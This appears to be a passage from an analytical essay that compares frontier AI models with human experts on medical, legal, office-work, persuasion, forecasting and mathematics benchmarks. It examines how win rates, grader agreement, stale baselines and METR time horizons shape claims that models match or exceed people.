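Most of the tests behind those trends have answers that a program can check. No answer key covers everything a treatment plan or a legal memo should get right, so for such work researchers give the same cases to credentialed professionals and to a model, remove anything that identifies the source of each response, and have other experts grade the responses.

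### What a win rate measures

In some studies, graders score each piece of work on its own. In others, they compare a person's work with a model's and choose the better one. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. If a tie counts as half a win, a model that matches the professionals scores 50%.

Many published figures count a tie as a full win, which puts parity above 50%. Suppose a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 35. Its "wins or ties" figure is 65%, but the professionals' figure is 60% by the same method. If t is the share of ties, two equally good competitors each score 50% + t/2, so a model that scores exactly 50% is behind unless there were no ties.

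Parity also means parity with the professionals who took part. A model whose work was always better than that of 85% of accountants and always worse than that of the other 15% would win 85% of comparisons with randomly chosen accountants, without ever beating one of the top 15%. A high win rate therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling at the level of the best people in the field.

In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, three language models all scored higher overall than an attending physician (a fully qualified hospital doctor), who got 80% right. A more senior chief physician scored higher than the models, most clearly on questions that required reasoning. The study tested only one doctor at each level, so the gap between these two could reflect individual differences rather than seniority.

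### Doctors' reasoning on paper

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of doctors in six experiments. The title of the December 2024 preprint began with "Superhuman performance", but the version *Science* published in April 2026 dropped the word "Superhuman".

Three of the experiments used written cases and had scores from doctors for comparison. Residents are doctors still training in a speciality.

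| Task | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the reasoning in 20 teaching cases (share of perfect scores) | 98% | Attendings 35%, residents 22% |
| Deciding what to do next in five cases (median score) | 89% | 34% with ordinary reference sources, 41% with GPT-4 |
| Diagnosing six unpublished cases (median score) | 97% | 74% with ordinary reference sources, 76% with GPT-4 |

The gap in the last row could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between cases and doctors, it was 20 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 41. The model listed a median of 92% of the dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses when a patient first arrived, but this was not significantly higher than the share listed by attendings or residents.

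The 55-point gap in the middle row has drawn the most criticism. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a published letter by allenlimd, argues that the gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than the doctors. The doctors' answers came from an earlier study, and the article reports blind grading only for a later experiment with emergency patients. The marking scheme also awards points for particular items, which favours whoever writes down the most, and a model can easily list ten more steps where a busy doctor would name the next one and stop. Listing more items can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can do that too and scored only 42%.

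Data from real patients provide a better test, but only 5% of more than 500 studies of clinical AI used them, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. For their sixth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. They took the text in each patient's record at three moments: arrival, the emergency doctor's first assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The o1 model, GPT-4o and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attendings then graded the lists without knowing their source.

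| Lists containing the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The blinding worked. When asked whether a person or a model had written each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of them and the other for 94%. The graders also compared the lists with a true diagnosis, so they didn't have to rely on taste.

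On arrival, the model correctly diagnosed 51 patients, and the two doctors correctly diagnosed 42 and 38. By admission, the model had 62 right, Physician 1 had 60 and Physician 2 had 53, so the gap between the doctors was larger than the model's lead over the better one. Both doctors were specialists in internal medicine. An experienced emergency physician might have done better with the sparse notes available on arrival, when the model's lead was widest.

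In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the study but objected to a press release claiming that the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to offer a second opinion, not to manage a patient. Doctors normally also see and hear the patient, and Brodeur and colleagues point out that their results cover only text. They call for prospective trials, which would follow new patients whose doctors use the model during treatment.

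In a study that Tao Tu and colleagues at Google published in *Nature* in 2025, actors playing patients worked through 159 scenarios by text chat, once with AMIE, the company's medical model, and once with one of 20 primary care doctors. The actors didn't know which they were talking to. Specialist doctors who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. But few doctors are used to consulting by text, the usual medium for a language model, and the same doctors might have come across much better in person.

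### Office work: GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and real estate brokers. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and includes the occupations in each sector that consist mostly of computer work and have the highest total pay.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants to write tasks, and at least three people reviewed every task.

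The published comparisons use 220 of the tasks, half of which take a professional five hours or more. Each model made three attempts at a task. Three graders from the same occupation compared each attempt with the human product, both unlabeled, and took over an hour per comparison on average. That makes nine comparisons per task and nearly 2,000 per model.

In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came top with 47.6% wins or ties, which was below parity even with ties counted in its favour. The paper also gives win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports very different results by April 2026.

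| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties. Models moved past the professionals' standard within seven months of the 2025 scores near 50%, so those scores did not mark a plateau.

Some of the rise may come from training on similar tasks, which any developer can do because OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for all 220 tasks. OpenAI also made both GDPval and the model at the top of the table. It has since left GDPval out of its main announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which lists dozens of other scores.

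A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. For the tasks that GPT-5 lost, Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate the model's work. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, and about 3% were catastrophic. Insulting a customer or recommending fraud would count as catastrophic. An assistant that made one such mistake in a hundred tasks could be a liability even if it won most of the others.

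In another 23% of the ratings, the experts disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work. Adding these cases to GPT-5's score would be a mistake, because the researchers re-examined only its losses. Re-examining its wins would presumably have overturned some of those too.

### Work that comes with its own instructions

The main criticism of GDPval is that its tasks are self-contained. The prompt supplies everything the worker needs to know, while in a real job workers have to find out what the client wants and which of several conflicting spreadsheets is current. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also left out tasks that depend on proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people.

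One experiment on the problem cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find particular data and how to approach the job. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A person would probably also do worse with less information, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the same complaint and has built a rival test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) also object to choosing occupations by their share of GDP, because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields such as chip design and finance. The best model scored 12% on their test. One finance task, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, requires a model to find the facts of a private equity deal in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and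 law.

The 12% on GDPx and GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval conflict less than they seem to, because GDPx counts tasks that a model completes correctly, while GDPval counts tasks on which graders like the model's work at least as much as a person's. If professionals completed only 10% of the GDPx tasks under the same conditions, a model that completed 12% would have done better than they did. Still, the finance example suggests that models that write a good report from a tidy folder may be much worse at tidying the folder.

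### Legal research

Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared AI products with practising lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Six large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. The lawyers came from another firm, were experienced in research for clients, and had two weeks to answer using any tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing who had written it.

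Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, citing good sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69%. The four AI products, ChatGPT and three specialised legal tools, scored between 74% and 78%. The AI products produced their answers in July 2025, so newer models might do better.

The AI products' lead may partly reflect the length of their answers. Lawyers received fewer scores of zero than the AI products but lost more marks for incomplete answers. Vals AI thinks this is because lawyers write short, direct answers, which can omit points that the reference answer includes. A client who wants to know whether she can end a lease may prefer the lawyer's paragraph to the model's two pages, even though the longer answer would score higher.

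The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, especially where the answer depended on context or on the laws of several states. Vals AI also says that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points when they were ahead. Those numbers would give the products an overall lead of about 21 points, but the actual lead was between 5 and 9. At least one of the margins must be defined differently, so only the overall scores are safe to use.

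Companies could withdraw their products before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that key suppliers were missing, and that at least one major supplier took part and then kept its results private. Suppliers with poor results have the most reason to withdraw, so the published range probably overstates how well AI products perform as a group.

In an earlier study by the same company, however, lawyers outperformed AI on one research task. According to LawNext's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025), lawyers scored 70.1% at finding information in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, while an AI tool called Oliver scored 55.2%. Oliver did better than the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them.

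### How often graders agree

All these results depend on the graders, who often disagree. In GDPval, two experts grading the same work agreed 71% of the time. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a test of financial and legal advice, two experts agreed 79.6% of the time. The doctors who graded the emergency cases gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, although they were choosing from several grades rather than picking a winner.

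Disagreement of this size pulls every win rate towards 50%. Suppose one of two products really is better, and each grader picks it with probability q, independently of the other graders. Ignoring ties, two graders agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 71% makes q about 82%. If the model's work is truly better in a share w of the comparisons, the win rate that the study measures is

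wq + (1 − w)(1 − q)

Random errors by graders make a model look closer to parity with professionals than it is, but they can't move its win rate across 50%. For example, a model that is better on 70% of the tasks could have a measured win rate of 63%, and one that is better on 40% could have a measured win rate of 44%.

They also limit how high a model can score. With q at 82%, a model whose work was better every time would still win only 82% of the comparisons. The best models' recent GDPval scores, from 80% to 85%, are near this limit. So a plateau on GDPval in the next few years could come from the graders, even if the models kept improving.

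The limit isn't exact, and ties would raise the published figure. The calculation is also too simple, because it implies that no model should score below 18%, yet GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Graders evidently agree more when one product is much worse, as Patwardhan and colleagues found when they compared weak models with strong ones. If graders also agree more when the model's work is much better than the person's, win rates well above 85% are possible.

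### Recognising better work

Silver and Sutton's objection that human raters can't reward a strategy they fail to appreciate applies to these studies too. It is more serious for graders comparing two marketing plans, who have no correct answer to check against, than for the doctors who graded the emergency cases. Those doctors knew the true diagnosis, so they could credit a model for naming a disease they would have missed themselves.

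Experts can prefer a model's work to that of their peers. GDPval's graders did so most of the time in 2026, as did MFA writers who compared fine-tuned models' imitations of famous authors with those by other trained writers. So graders probably don't simply mark down whatever differs from their own habits. But choosing a better version of a familiar spreadsheet doesn't show that they would recognise the value of an approach new to their profession. For example, a panel of gastroenterologists in 1975 would probably have marked down a plan to treat stomach ulcers with antibiotics.

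Researchers could use cases with known outcomes to measure how well experts recognize better work when it is unconventional. They could show experts pairs of old treatment plans or business forecasts, hide what happened next, and ask which was better. If the experts did no better than chance when the better one was unconventional, their preferences couldn't be evidence for or against a ceiling.

### Length, polish and motive

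Appearance influences graders. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was the most accurate model in their first comparison, but Claude Opus 4.1 did best on formatting and layout and won more often. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs initially contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its work carefully, especially how its files looked on the page, its win rate rose by 5 points.

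Formatting is part of the job, since a report full of black squares isn't fit to send to a client. But grading goes wrong if graders prefer good layout to better analysis. A grader with an hour can see at once that a slide is ugly, but might never find the wrong figure in row 300 of a spreadsheet. OpenAI allows for one form of this problem by publishing "length-adjusted" results on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers.

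Blinding doesn't remove these influences, and a response's style can also reveal that a model wrote it. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Graders who noticed could have scored those responses lower or higher depending on their opinion of AI.

The professionals' circumstances matter as much as the graders'. GDPval comes closest to normal conditions because its human products are based on real work, and the people who made them had chosen the task and knew its background, which if anything favours the humans. The lawyers in the Vals study had enough time and their usual tools, but they had no client and couldn't ask a follow-up question. The two doctors in the emergency study read about patients they would never meet, and their mistakes had no consequences. People in that position may well put in less effort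 than they would at work. Higher stakes wouldn't make a model's output more careful, so low stakes probably make the model look better by comparison.

### Scores that bunch below the experts

In *Top AI Models Still Fall Short of Expert Judgment* (2026), the company Pearl gave 25 models about 510 questions that licensed professionals had also answered, on subjects such as law, health and pets. Pearl scored each model on how well its answers matched the experts' judgment. The top four models all scored between 71.9% and 72.7%, and Pearl concludes that the best systems may be converging below expert level.

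GPT-5 scored 72.5% on Pearl's test and GPT-5.5 scored 72.7%, but on GDPval they scored 39% and 85%. The two GDPval figures may treat ties differently, but no plausible number of ties would explain a gap that large. So either GPT-5.5 got much better at producing files and hardly any better at giving advice, or Pearl's test can't measure the improvement.

Disagreement among the experts could explain why. If two lawyers would agree only 73% of the time, a model as good as either will also score about 73%, and so may a model better than both. Pearl doesn't report in its announcement how often its experts agree with one another. Pearl also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells a service that combines AI with human experts.

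Pearl could settle the matter by having some of its professionals answer questions that others had already answered, and scoring them the same way as the models. A score around 73% would mean the plateau comes from disagreement between experts, while a score of 90% would mean the models had stalled below the professionals.

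## Contests decided by outcomes and proofs

Disagreement between experts may explain the plateau on Pearl's test, but it doesn't affect a contest decided by donations, events or a proof checker. A model can win such a contest with a method that experts would have marked down.

### Persuasion

A persuader succeeds by changing someone's mind or getting them to give money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured both outcomes in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people recruited online.

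In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The table gives the change in agreement compared with participants who chatted with a model about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, in points |
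|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of 1,154 online workers, chosen by tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 12.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. The models still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

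Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was. All 318 estimates, which cover 275 people, were below the models' average, the highest by 4 points. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, but even without that adjustment only three were clearly above the models. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as persuasive as the models. The models are therefore superhuman in Cunningham's strong sense, at least for this group and for text chat. They also led on all ten proposals, but that result doesn't compare them with the best person on each proposal, as the super-strong sense requires.

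The models' main advantage seems to be speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. To see how much this mattered, the researchers limited the models to about 55 words per message and delayed their replies by about 92 seconds. They also gave 43 debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The slowed models and the coached debaters tied (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). At full speed, the models beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

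Slowing the models down also cut the number of checkable factual claims they made, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations across a few groups. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false. The slowdown was an experiment, but it changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

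At human speed and length, the models argued about as well as the best-trained people, as someone who believes in a ceiling would expect. At full speed, they won by saying more. However, the word limit may have hurt the models more than the debaters, who were writing at their natural length. The chat software handicapped the debaters, too, by blocking pasting and not letting them type while they waited for a reply.

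In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a model about something unrelated. Each person then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6p per person and Claude by 21.3p, about three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p gap between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3p to 18.1p.

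Canvassers usually work face to face, where they might do better, and giving away part of an unexpected £1 is easier than signing up for a monthly payment. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found that neither Claude nor the canvassers had a lasting effect on donations.

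### Forecasting

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. They seem to have caught up slightly sooner. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems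 were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for recent news. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute thinks the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that hasn't been updated since. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute says that its statistical method for adjusting for the time gap becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

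*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's data, reports that the superforecasters' score on the market questions rests on only 57 resolved questions. It also found that by 11 August 2026 no entrant had reliably beaten the market price it was given. A system could therefore have done about as well by copying the price, which reflects what other forecasters already think.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a four-month forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Bots also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. On 20 August, the leading bot had 660.6 points and the best human had 620.6, a gap of about 6%, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under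 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

Liang's bot beat every entrant, which is again the strong sense, but the entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also gives the most points to the forecasters who stay closest to the truth for longest, so a bot that checks the news around the clock can gain points even if its judgment is no better than a person's.

Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, also compares bots with professional forecasters more directly. Its team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions over the same period, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. A head-to-head score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

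| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals who beat every bot |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 9 of 10 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 4 of 10 |

Metaculus calculates that the spring gap could easily be due to chance, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the same for the summer gap. The bot team is therefore roughly level with the professionals' combined forecast, which is Cunningham's medium standard. No single bot meets the strong standard, because at least four professionals finished ahead of every bot.

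Contests of this size can't detect small differences in skill. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%. A perfect forecaster, who says 70% each time, has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while someone who always says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The difference between their scores varies a lot from one question to the next. It would take about 340 independent questions, compared with the 99 in the spring comparison, for the average gap to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

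A gap near zero for two seasons looks like the start of a plateau at the human level, as the ceiling argument predicts, but it could also reflect a limit on how predictable the events are. Hindustan Times points out that weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. If both teams are close to the limit of what anyone can know about elections or oil prices, neither can outscore the other by much. Top human forecasters also now use AI for their research, so the human baseline rises as the models improve.

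Some bot makers bet real money. FutureSearch, a startup whose bot came fifth in the Cup, had made 6% on $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi since June, and a developer of another bot had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These stories are weak evidence, since people whose bots lost money are less likely to publicise it.

Models may be weaker at conditional questions, the forecasts that matter most for decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, discusses these questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts told the blog that models were improving but probably still behind the top superforecasters. Conditional questions are also harder to score,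 because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had won.

### Olympiad problems and open problems

A model's score at the International Mathematical Olympiad can't show that it is better than the best people. The contestants are school pupils, and the organisers already have solutions to all six problems. The maximum score is 42 points, which at least one pupil reaches in most years, so a model that gets full marks has usually only tied with a pupil.

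Open problems have no such limit, but someone has to check that they really are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had in fact found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős problems, lists 1,217, of which 652 were still unsolved in September 2026. Many of these have attracted little attention.

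*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Bloom chose 68 of the unsolved problems that seemed to him most difficult and interesting. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026), each problem had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Epoch AI states every problem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that can check proofs automatically. A model passes only if it proves or disproves the exact statement it was given. It has one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It can't use the internet, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

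GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, taking 15 hours on one and 16 on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. In extra attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Epoch AI puts the computing cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved.

One of the five, for example, concerns sets of numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the largest number in the second is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts.

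For some problems, the budget mattered more than luck. Each solution to the three additional problems cost more than the $300 limit, so the official run would have missed them. Astra solved the original two problems on every attempt, six for one and four for the other, but 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced no solutions.

Epoch AI's score probably understates what Astra can do, because the model has to write its proof in Lean as well as find it. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, about distances between points, its proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version is 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it includes a full derivation of a deep result that is only cited in the 18-page proof.

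On these five problems, Astra did better than everyone who had tried them, and its solutions are knowledge-creating in Cunningham's sense. But it would be too generous to call Astra superhuman in the super-strong sense on the whole test. Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve, so the best human answers to all 68 score zero and a single proof beats them. A fair list would also include problems of similar difficulty that people have solved, with the solutions removed from the model's training data. Mathematicians would probably do better than Astra on many of those, although they have had decades to work on some problems and Astra had three days.

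### What has been checked

The Lean results are the most certain, provided each Lean statement matches the original problem. Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 statements from a library maintained by Google DeepMind and had AI write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.

In August 2026, a month before Astra's release, OpenAI announced ten results that the model had produced in fields such as group theory and lattice cryptography. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra solved these long-standing problems or made "substantial progress" on them, so not all ten are complete solutions. The results came with Lean proofs, but none had been peer reviewed when SiliconANGLE covered the announcement on 2 August. Zvi warns in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that a valid Lean proof may not prove the claim OpenAI attached to it.

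OpenAI followed this in October with a much larger release. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). By 29 October, 17 of Epoch AI's 68 problems had solutions from humans or AI, and Epoch AI says OpenAI's release solved many of them at once.

| Results | How far they have been checked | What people contributed |
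|---|---|---|
| Astra's five solutions in Epoch AI's attempts | Lean proofs of statements fixed in advance | Choosing the problems and preparing the statements |
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Lean proofs, but no peer review at the time of the announcement | Choosing the problems, and help with the manuscripts and the Lean proofs |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Lean proofs for many, while the rest are less certain | Not clear |

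OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the mathematical arguments for the August results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much guidance people gave the model or how many other problems it failed to solve. Ten successes in 12 attempts would be much stronger evidence of ability than ten in 1,000. Epoch AI publishes the full list of problems in its test and counts every failure, so the success rate is known.

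Choosing the problem may be a large contribution. Zvi notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved one of the ten August results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces, and perhaps nobody had asked them before. Knowing that a problem has a solution also helps, even without a hint, because the solver knows which answer to aim for and that the effort isn't wasted.

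### Imitation and later training

The verified proofs are strong evidence against a ceiling on what language models can do in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about what imitation alone can achieve, because OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

Feedback from outcomes also helps the forecasting bots. Their makers can test a bot on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and repeat the test as often as they like. Human forecasters can't practice this way because they can't forget a result they already know. The models in the persuasion study didn't get this kind of practice during the study, but they had all been trained further after pretraining, and their instructions used the strategy that earlier research had found most persuasive.

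To test imitation alone, researchers would have to enter a model that had only been pretrained. Persuasion would be the easiest contest for this, because such a model could play a champion debater by continuing the transcript of a conversation. If it beat the real champions while limited to their speed and message length, that would be direct evidence that imitation can surpass its best sources at a skill people care about.

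## Work on which models remain below skilled people

Models do worse on tasks that a knowledgeable person has to assess than on tasks with a quick automatic check, such as a proof checker or a donation total. They also struggle with long projects whose information is spread over many files. A low score on such work is evidence of a ceiling only if it has stopped rising, since a model that is improving quickly from a low start hasn't yet reached one.

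Models still do worse than people on judgment tasks, though they have improved over the past year, according to METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). METR also tested checkable tasks, on which the length of work that the best models can finish is still growing exponentially.

### How METR measures the length of a task

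Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

To find that point, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The curve predicts the chance of success, p, from the time t that an expert needs for the task:

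p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which p is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of completing it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of around 16 hours in spring 2026 and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. These figures fit a β of 1, because 80% success means odds of 4 to 1, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

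Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He is right that the headline figure is weak evidence of reliability. But professionals don't complete every 16-hour task correctly either, so 99% reliability would be a fair standard for comparison only if people met it.

The time horizon also can't show that a model is better than an expert. People can do the tasks, and a model with a one-week horizon fails half of the week-long ones, while a skilled person might succeed at most of them. A lengthening horizon shows that models are catching up on longer work, but they could still plateau later.

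### From 50 minutes to a working week

In early 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and Ziegler and colleagues found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the earlier rate and tenfold at the later one.

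The rise surprised people who follow these measurements closely. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, she considered the forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

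She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, though, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the suite has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, only 31 were eight hours or longer, up from 14. The November update adds much longer tasks, which should help separate the strongest models.

The other problem Cotra mentions remains, which is that the human times for long tasks are often guesses. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If every estimate were twice the true figure, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be correct. The doubling time could be wrong only if the estimates are off by a different factor for longer tasks. Suppose they are right for 5-hour tasks but twice too high for 40-hour tasks. A model whose horizon rose from 5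 hours to an estimated 40 would appear to have improved eightfold, or three doublings, when the true improvement was fourfold, or two. A real doubling time of 5.4 months would then look like 3.6 months.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also argues that the sample of people in METR's original work was too small and too close to METR's own circle to represent professionals in general. He thinks the tasks are unrealistic too, and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. For example, none of the tasks involves working with other agents, few penalize mistakes, and software scores them all. Automatic scoring excludes most work that calls for a value judgment.

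These criticisms cast more doubt on the length of the time horizon than on its upward trend. Even if a "working week" turned out to mean a day or two of a good specialist's time, the best models would still have progressed well beyond tasks of less than an hour. METR's measurements show no apparent stall on checkable tasks.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

For one of its new judgment tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use. METR staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

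According to the same article, METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

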